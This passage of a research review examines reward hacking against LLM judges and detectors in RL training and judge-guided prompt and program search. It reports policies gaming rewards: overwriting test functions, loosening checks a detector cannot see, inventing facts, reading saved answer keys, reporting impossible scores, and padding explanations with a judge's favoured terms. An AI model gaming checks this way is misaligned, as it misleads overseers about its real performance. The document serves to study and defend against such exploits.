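average reward of a hack = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

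For honest attempts, Wong and colleagues use a success rate of 35%, which is typical of the point at which hacking begins to spread. One honest attempt in ten also loses 3 points to a false alarm:

average reward of an honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

A hack therefore earns 0.45 less than an honest attempt, so training makes hacks less likely.

Wong and colleagues give no such figures for screening, so this simplified calculation is not theirs, though it uses their numbers. Screening removes nine hacks in ten, and the tenth still receives a reward of 3.5. Honest attempts that remain in the update receive 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average, because screening subtracts nothing from them. While hacks are rare, the group mean is close to 1.55, so a surviving hack is 1.95 above it. The nine removed hacks have no effect, so the average push toward hacking, over all ten, is 0.1 ×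 1.95, or about +0.2. Screening therefore makes hacks more common, while the penalty makes them less common with the same detector and errors.

More generally, let *h* be the share of hacks that the detector flags, *f* the share of honest attempts that it flags, and P the size of the penalty. Then

- average push on a hack under the penalty = 1.95 − P · (*h* − *f*)
- average push on a hack under screening = 1.95 · (1 − *h*)

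The table applies these formulas, with P = 3, to the simulated detectors and to the real ones as they performed before training.

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Push under the penalty | Push under screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | −0.45 | +0.20 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | +0.75 | +0.59 |
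| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | +0.04 | +0.64 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | +0.71 | +0.96 |

Screening slows the spread of hacks but can't reverse it, because no screening formula pushes the model away from hacking while some hacks still get full reward. A penalty can reverse it if it is large enough and the detector flags hacks much more often than honest work. Before training, the judge's penalty almost exactly offset the advantage of hacking, so even a little evasion would have made hacks more rewarding than honest work. The probe's penalty was too weak to offset that advantage even at the start.

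By the same arithmetic, a veto that cancels the whole reward would leave hacks with an average reward of 0.35 and honest attempts with 1.40 under the 90% detector. This would discourage hacking more than the penalty does, but neither study tested a veto.

The calculation leaves out evasion, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and differences between problems. It also gives screening a slight advantage over the penalty at 70% accuracy, whereas *Steering RL Training* found that penalties prevented hacking better at both 90% and 70%.

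### Why the difficulty of the problems matters

GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so whether the penalty is large enough depends on how hard each problem is. Under the 90% detector, an honest attempt at a problem that the policy solves with probability *q* earns 0.2 + 3*q* on average. A hack earns 0.8 even with the penalty, which is more than an honest attempt earns when *q* is below 20%. The policy solved about 20% of the training problems before training, so the penalty would have been too small on many of them.

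*Steering RL Training* describes a run in which this happened. The simulated detector stayed 90% accurate, but hacks earned an average reward of 0.8 while wrong answers earned 0.5, and hacking became the dominant behavior. Raising the penalty to 4 points would have reduced the average reward for hacks to −0.1, but it would also have penalized honest answers more heavily when the detector flagged them by mistake.

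Making the problems easier raises the reward for honest work without changing the detector. When Wong and colleagues used training problems that the policy could initially solve 49% of the time, 60% of runs without a detector ended in hacking, down from 100%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. The results barely changed when they extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, so the easier problems had not merely postponed the hacking.

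Easier problems help less when the judge is used for screening. A hack that passes the screen gets the same reward as a correct program, so its reward stays above the group mean until nearly every honest attempt succeeds.

### How screening failed in practice

The earlier study used several detectors to compare penalties with screening, including a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge that gave yes/no verdicts. Each combination of method and detector had three training runs of 200 steps. Across all detectors, the final hacking rate exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty. Screening's one advantage was that policies solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than under a penalty with an equally accurate detector. When a detector mistakenly flags an honest answer, a penalty discourages everything in the answer, whereas screening only wastes it.

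With the Claude judge, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking. In one, the policy's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The judge then flagged nearly everything, so few answers remained in each update, and almost all of those were hacks. When so few answers remain, each missed hack has a large effect on the policy. Three runs are too few to estimate how often screening fails this way, but the mechanism follows directly from how screening works.

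Screening can fail even with perfect labels. In the later study, Wong and colleagues screened out every hack, yet hacking still took over in four of ten runs. They counted a program as a hack only if it would have failed the real tests, so correct programs that also replaced the test function kept their full reward. Training on these programs reinforced replacing the test function. The policy then did this on problems it couldn't solve, and nothing discouraged it because screening never punishes a hack.

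The labels covered too little behaviour, and a broader definition could have prevented this failure, so the researchers later paired screening with a more sensitive detector. In the earlier, shorter study, a penalty with perfect labels kept hacking near 0%, while screening allowed 0.9%. A constraint that only excludes bad outputs therefore needs to cover related behaviour too, whereas a penalty seems to discourage some of it indirectly.

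### Detectors with a complete blind spot

Penalties and screening differ less when a detector always misses one kind of hack. In the programming example, a hack of that kind would keep its full 3.5 points under either method. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using simple programs as detectors instead of language model judges.

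In the main task, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and also return the code that checks the answer. It could cheat by disabling the check or by loosening one of its conditions, but the detector could detect only disabled checks. Before reinforcement learning, the model disabled the check in 2.0% of its answers and loosened it in 1.6%. When trained without the detector, it learned to disable the check in most of its answers. When trained with a penalty for detected cheating, it never disabled the check but loosened it in about 26% of its answers. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

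A developer who relied on this detector would have seen no hacks. Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on six toy tasks, and almost all the hacks that remained under either penalties or screening were undetectable.

GRAFT is a proposed method that uses a detector in a third way, without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new weights to the model. Flagged answers update only one set, while all other answers update both. After training, the developer deletes the set that learned from flagged answers.

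This may work partly because detected hacks still earn reward during training. As in repeated selection, a new kind of hack spreads only if it scores better than the average answer. If the policy already earns full reward from a hack that the detector recognizes, a different hack offers little extra. A penalty removes the detectable hack, which gives an undetectable one a larger advantage over the average answer.

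In the main task, the policy disabled the check in up to 38% of its answers before GRAFT deleted the weights. After the deletion, hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero. The success rate on a version of the task without loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. However, the deleted weights can also contain useful skills, and GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than penalties did. If the policy produces only hacks during training, it has no legitimate successes to learn from.

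Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often such failures occur. A judge is unlikely to have a blind spot as clear-cut as those detectors have. But a judge that always accepts one kind of bad answer would cause the same problem whether it was used as a fixed penalty or as a screen, and a larger penalty would not help.

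### Results in the medical and biography tasks

Wong and colleagues applied their findings from programming to two other tasks. In the medical task, agreeing with a mistaken patient still earned 0.5 out of 1. Half of the patients' suggestions were correct, so a policy that agreed with every patient would earn 0.75 on average. The original model could earn much less by answering the standard training questions unaided, because it was right about 25% of the time.

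In the biography task, the policy wrote a paragraph about a famous person. Its reward combined the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and a judge's grade for quality. Doubling the weight on the number of facts led the policy to invent facts.

In the improved set-ups, the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging an answer and replaced some difficult training examples with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, still as a penalty, and switched the probe from a penalty to screening. The table shows how hacking changed compared with training without a detector.

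| Task | Detector | Standard set-up | Improved set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Medical | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |

In the medical task, both improved detectors reduced hacking to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. A low threshold was important because the standard judge had flagged only 14% of hacks in a test before training. The improved probe flagged 75% of hacks but also 48% of other answers, so screening discarded many honest answers. A penalty would have caused a serious problem by taking points from nearly half of the honest answers.

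Wong and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered. In the medical task, every change helped, including switching the probe to screening. In the biography task, the judge's success depended on the lower threshold and the more capable model, while screening and easier examples made the probe slightly worse.

The biography task also shows that an overall score can be misleading. Wong and colleagues calculated this score by adding the separate scores without the extra weight on detail. The policy that invented facts scored 1.46, while the policy trained with the improved judge scored 1.25. But the reference text supported only 11% of the first policy's facts, compared with 32% of the second's. Training without the loophole raised this to 49%, so the judge's penalty stopped the hack but recovered only part of the accuracy that a better reward would have produced.

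### Training on a pass/fail cutoff

A fixed penalty and screening both reduce the judge's grade to a pass or a fail. This removes the incentive to exploit the judge for a higher grade, but also the incentive to improve an answer that already passes. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of losing the incentive to improve, on a task with an exact reward and no judge.

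The policy had to draw a box around an object in a photograph. Its reward was the overlap between its box and the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Two versions of the policy trained on a pass/fail reward, one with a cutoff at 0.5 and one at 0.75. A third trained on the full range of scores with the paper's own method, which maximizes

average over all cutoffs *t* from 0 to 1 of log(probability that the reward exceeds *t*)

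With a pass/fail reward, every cutoff describes the same event, and the formula becomes the logarithm of the pass rate. The other two versions maximized this quantity, so the three differed only in how much of the score they used. The table shows the share of test images whose overlap exceeded each level.

| Reward in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
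| Pass/fail, cutoff 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass/fail, cutoff 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Full range of scores | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each pass/fail policy did as well as the third policy up to its own cutoff and much worse above it. Drawing more samples per image during training did not close the gap, because a pass/fail reward gives a barely acceptable box the same score as a nearly perfect one.

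A developer who sets a medical gate at 7 should therefore expect many answers that deserve a 7 and few that deserve a 10, unless the other reward also favours sounder answers. That is fine if a 7 is good enough, since training can then focus on readability, but if every extra point of soundness has value, the cutoff discards useful information from the judge. With a fallible judge, a policy might reach some of the scores above 7 by flattery, so ignoring those scores may help. This experiment can't measure that benefit because its reward was exact.

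### What a third grade reveals

A pass/fail cutoff also hides some changes in the policy from the developer. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a cutoff. Multiplying every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive number leaves every verdict unchanged. With a cutoff of 7, for example, doubling the distances turns a 6 into a 5, which still fails, and an 8 into a 9, which still passes.

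If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the pass rate for a cutoff *t* is

pass rate = Φ((μ − *t*) / σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The pass rate depends only on the ratio, so a policy with a mean of 8 and a spread of 1 passes 84% of the time, and so does one with a mean of 9 and a spread of 2.

Suppose the judge also reports whether an answer scores below 5. The first policy scores below 5 in 0.1% of its answers and the second in 2.3%. Each cutoff gives one equation relating the mean and the spread, so two cutoffs determine both. Cole proves that for normally distributed scores, a third grade on every criterion removes this kind of ambiguity, even when the developer can see every combination of verdicts across many criteria.

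Cole tested this with a Qwen3.5-27B judge that graded mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. Stretching the fitted scores for one criterion by a factor of 1.5 never changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts. With three grades instead of pass/fail, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time for every criterion. However, the test used the exact distributions before and after the change, which a developer would have to estimate.

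Some changes can't be detected with any number of grades. If a new writing style raises the scores on every criterion in the same pattern as a real improvement would, even exact scores can't distinguish the two. Cole constructed a pair of policies with identical grade distributions whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Only evidence from outside the judge could reveal such a difference.

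Ordinary training was not observed to produce a perfectly hidden exploit. Ten runs rewarded presentation at the expense of soundness, and the verdicts in all ten departed from the pattern that Cole's model predicts for ordinary improvement. Four searches through recorded answers also found no natural example of a perfectly hidden exploit. However, these searches covered a small part of what a policy might learn. Cole's model also fitted the mathematics and science data only roughly, and it failed on medical conversations, where improvements may affect each criterion differently.

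Cole recommends keeping at least three grades and rewarding them with 0, 0.5 and 1. The proof supports recording the middle grade, but it doesn't show that rewarding that grade reduces hacking. Partial credit helps a policy that rarely passes, but it also gives the policy another boundary at which to exploit the judge. A developer can instead ask the judge for three grades, reward only a full pass, and use the middle grade to watch for changes that don't show up in the pass rate.

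## Prompt and program search guided by a judge

A developer can improve an AI system without retraining its model by changing the instructions the model receives or the program that runs it. In the medical example, an edit might add a line telling the model to ask which drugs the patient already takes. Language models can now write such edits in a loop. One model proposes an edit, the system runs with it on test questions, a judge assesses the result, and the loop keeps the edit or restores the previous version. The next proposal starts from the version that was kept. An exploit that enters a prompt this way affects every later answer, whereas best-of-N has to find an exploit again for each question.

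### Ranking candidates and approving changes

In some loops, the judge scores each new version, and the loop keeps it only if it scores higher than the current best. After many rounds, the remaining version is the one the judge scored highest. This is like best-of-N, except that each proposal can also build on the judge's comments about earlier ones.

Other loops use the judge to approve or reject each change. If the judge wrongly accepts a change, the next edit builds on it, so mistakes can accumulate.

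*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how often this happens. An agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps, and neither the agent nor the judge could see its figures. The judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the complete files, the edit and its own past verdicts, and was instructed to reject by default.

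In three runs of six edits each, 8 of the 18 edits raised sign-ups. The judge accepted five of those eight and four of the other ten, so 44% of the edits it accepted did not help. The site ended with 87 sign-ups on average, down from a peak of 100. When the simulator decided which edits to keep instead of the judge, the site ended with 113.

The same judge accepted no useless edits in a second task, where it could check the requirements, such as word count, on the page. In the first task, then, it seems to have lacked information more than ability. Some of its mistakes there were also debatable. When the agent removed email verification, the judge objected that this would only add unverified sign-ups, but the simulator counted the change as an improvement.

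With the simulator as the gate, the experiment also tested hiding its figures from the agent and returning only "accepted" or "rejected". This lowered the final result from 113 sign-ups to 110, well within the variation between runs. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of one-bit feedback from a hidden test, because a score the agent never sees can't become its new target.

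### Failures in a production system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a judge-guided loop in commercial use. The system, PROCTOR, rewrites prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. Wahi ran such loops for several months and describes eleven ways the evaluation went wrong.

One of them is a clear case of exploiting a judge. In a compliance task, the model had to find defective clauses and explain what was wrong with them, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimizer found that the judge favoured certain terms and edited the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

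Other failures had little to do with the judge's assessments. In early tests, agents found saved answer keys on their computer and scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. Another failure came from data that mislabeled some defective contracts as acceptable. The optimizer deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match those labels.

Wahi also used a loop to improve a judge. The judge rated software quality on a five-point scale, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the code that parsed them defaulted to 3 every time. The constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the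 broken prompt.

A later version of the judge matched the reference score exactly for 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If the full set includes the same 12 matches out of 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop could also come from a change of grader, because senior engineers scored the first 15 directories and a language model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39.

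Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve agreement, but making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but has to follow a fixed output order. The explanation is sensible, though the gain amounts to five directories in a single run.

### Deterministic checks ahead of a judge

Wahi's remedy is to take the final decision away from the judge. In PROCTOR, every edit has to pass through three stages:

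1. Mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one example, normally more than two changes to the instructions, or any instruction to read files or run commands. They also reject it if the edited prompt no longer produces output in the required format.
2. A language model judge called the Teacher reads the edit. It assesses, among other things, whether a new rule is general or only memorizes a test case.
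3. The system runs with the edit on the training cases, and keeps it only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

In symbols, where M and T are the verdicts of the checks and the Teacher (1 for a pass), and R is the pass rate,

apply the edit only if M = 1 and T = 1; keep it only if R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt)

The Teacher can never override a mechanical rejection. Wahi infers that a judge should be an advisor, with less say than any check that can't be persuaded. Reviewing edits before testing them also saves money. In one run, diagnosing, writing and reviewing an edit used about 15,000 tokens, while testing used about 45 million.

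Over about 50 rounds of editing, Wahi counts 13 cases in which the safeguards stopped something:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The system passed a case that no honest answer could pass | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits after which the pass rate fell, and this is the best evidence against relying on it. In one case the pass rate dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%. The mechanical checks run first and the Teacher never reviews the edits they reject, so the log doesn't show how many of those it would have approved.

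Wahi overstates the safeguards' success by describing every case in the table as a bad change they prevented. The two edits with too many examples may have been harmless, since the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and did not mention the check's limit of one. The table lists the placeholder edit as a success, but Wahi writes elsewhere that the loop had promoted it and only a human audit caught it.

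A more serious problem is that a judge also determines part of the pass rate. The prompt that imitated the judge's favourite terms would probably get through the mechanical checks, and it would raise the pass rate. Testing it on new cases would not expose the problem, because the same judge would reward the same terms there. In PROCTOR's largest test, an edit raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. This is some evidence against memorization, though the held-out gain is only two cases, and it does not show whether the judge was right in either set. The Teacher, which is another language model, is the only remaining safeguard against such an exploit.

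Repeated attempts can also weaken the Teacher's check. An optimizer gets up to three attempts at an edit and remembers the Teacher's earlier objections when it revises. If the Teacher wrongly approved 20% of bad edits, a bad edit would get through 49% of the time over three independent attempts (1 − 0.8³). The rate could be higher in practice because the optimizer can use the objections to decide what to change. Wahi acknowledges this risk and limits the number of attempts partly because of it.

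An incident log like this one is much better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens or how well a remedy works. The log gives specific edits, scores and causes, several of which would be hard to anticipate from theory. But Wahi does not report how many edits the Teacher approved, so we can't calculate its false-accept rate, and there is no parallel run without the safeguards for comparison. All the models came from one family, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. A log also contains only the failures that somebody noticed, so an exploit that satisfied every check would be missing from it.

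*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) did compare runs with and without a safeguard, but with the roles reversed, so that a mechanical score ranked the candidate programs and a language model reviewer excluded those that cheated. The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The best known sum is about 2.636.

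Without the reviewer, GPT-5.2-codex wrote programs with scores above 10 billion. With the reviewer, no such score survived, and the best result was 2.636. After the researchers discarded every score above 3, the best result without the reviewer was also 2.636. No valid packing can score above 3, because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. In this task, a cap on the score therefore worked as well as a language model reviewer, although small differences mean little with only two runs per set-up. A cap would miss a program that cheated but reported a plausible score, such as 2.7.

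Mechanical checks miss mistakes that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a long text a model should keep in a limited memory. One program kept everything and scored well because the evaluator never checked whether the result fit the memory limit.

### Judge-guided searches that report gains

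Two projects report large improvements from searches in which a judge had much more authority than in PROCTOR. Only one of them confirmed the improvement with something other than a judge.

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each task into specific requirements, such as "the chart has a title". A GPT-4o judge gave a yes/no verdict on each one and wrote suggestions, and a smaller model revised the best of four candidates over three rounds. The judge's ratings rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on general language tasks and from 46 to 60 out of 100 on charts. These gains show that the search could satisfy the judge, but not that the outputs improved, because the search optimized for a judge's approval and a judge also did the final scoring.

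The results for software development are weaker. The share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9%, but the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. Those percentages match two tasks and one task out of 55, so the fall could easily be chance, but the search did not visibly improve the completion of whole tasks.

Zhao and colleagues defend the judge by showing that its scores stayed consistent when they repeated the assessment or added noise to the charts. Consistency is useful for ranking, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time is also consistent. On language tasks, they compared several rounds of search with a single attempt by the smaller model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) shows why that comparison is too easy. On a set of command-line tasks, evolving an agent's program did no better than simpler methods, such as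 repeated attempts, given the same budget.

An easy improvement is to have other judges score the final results. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 to choose prompts, then had judges from other model families grade the same answers. Its prompts still beat a rival method's under every judge. This makes an exploit specific to Llama less likely, but exploits can transfer between judges, as the training experiments showed.

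Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, ran a much stronger check. They evolved programs that control a shopping agent on WebShop, a simulated online store that calculates an exact reward for each purchase. The search had no access to this reward. Instead, a judge scored each candidate program on 500 shopping tasks over 40 rounds. They then used the exact reward to grade the winning programs on those tasks and on 500 new ones.

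The experiments used several kinds of judge. In one set-up, the model that wrote the programs also graded them, and in another, a judge followed a fixed rubric. JET's own judge was a program that combined a language model with ordinary code. An earlier search had improved this judge by comparing its scores with true rewards for buying clothes, and the main searches then used it unchanged for other products. The starting programs had an average true reward of about 0.31.

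| Judge | Judge's score for the winner | True reward, tasks used in the search | True reward, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model grading its own programs | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Fixed rubric | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| JET's improved judge | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

All three searches at least roughly doubled the true reward, so judge-guided search can produce real gains. The judges' scores would have been a poor guide to which search worked best. Self-grading gave the highest score to the worst result, while the fixed rubric's scores were 0.13 too low but still led to good programs.

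Better selection of the final program explains little of the difference between the two external judges. If the fixed-rubric search had always ended with the truly best program it had generated, its result would have risen only from 0.697 to 0.705. JET's judge instead guided the search to better programs through its scores and comments.

The search results depended heavily on the quality of the judge. With the original version of JET's judge, which had not yet been compared with true rewards, the search ended at 0.28, no better than where it began. The improved judge's advantage over the fixed rubric is less certain. In a second series of five runs with the same tasks and search procedure, the improved judge reached only 0.70, the same as the fixed rubric in the first series.

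JET also had favourable conditions for trusting a judge. Teng and colleagues had 500 labelled examples to train it, and the rule for the true reward was the same for clothes and for other products. The improved judge predicted rewards just as accurately with its language model turned off, so much of its accuracy came from ordinary code. But in one test, it gave purchases that deserved zero an average score of 0.40, while the fixed rubric gave them 0.15. Only 15 of 500 purchases were of this kind, but a longer search could make them more common.

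### Exploits close to ordinary behaviour

PROCTOR limits the size of an edit on the assumption that a search confined to small changes will not reach the judge's worst mistakes. Wahi uses a short calculation to show when this assumption fails, in the comparison of weights, selection and prompts that the introduction drew on. In this calculation, a system has five possible answers, and one of two imperfect judges grades them.

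| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First judge's score | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Second judge's score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Probability after search, first judge | 3% | 12% | 47% | 28% | 11% |
| Probability after search, second judge | 92% | 7% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

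The first judge overrates the rare answers 4 and 5, and the second overrates answer 1, which the system already gives half the time. To imitate a limited prompt search, Wahi changes the answers' probabilities only by multiplying them by exp(*t* · *f*), where *f* is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five answers, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The search picks the value of *t* between −2 and 2 that gives the highest average score.

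With the first judge, the limit helps. The average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.60, whereas best-of-N with thousands of draws would return answer 5 almost every time, for a true reward of 0.10. The same limit gives no protection with the second judge, whose average score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 while the true reward falls to 0.04. The harmful change has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the starting probabilities, compared with 1.22 for the helpful one, so a limit on KL divergence strict enough to prevent the harm would also rule out the full improvement.

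The calculation fits what happened in practice, although its numbers are invented and real prompts don't change probabilities so neatly. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when a model could rewrite a whole program file than when it could make only limited edits, so edit limits remove some exploits. They are unlikely to remove one like PROCTOR's, where the model already wrote explanations and needed only a short instruction about which words to use.

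Mistakes of this kind are at least easy to find in advance. A doctor who checked ten ordinary answers from the five-answer system would almost certainly see answer 1 and notice that the second judge overrated it. The doctor would have to check about 600 such answers to have a 95% chance of seeing answer 5, where the first judge made its mistake.
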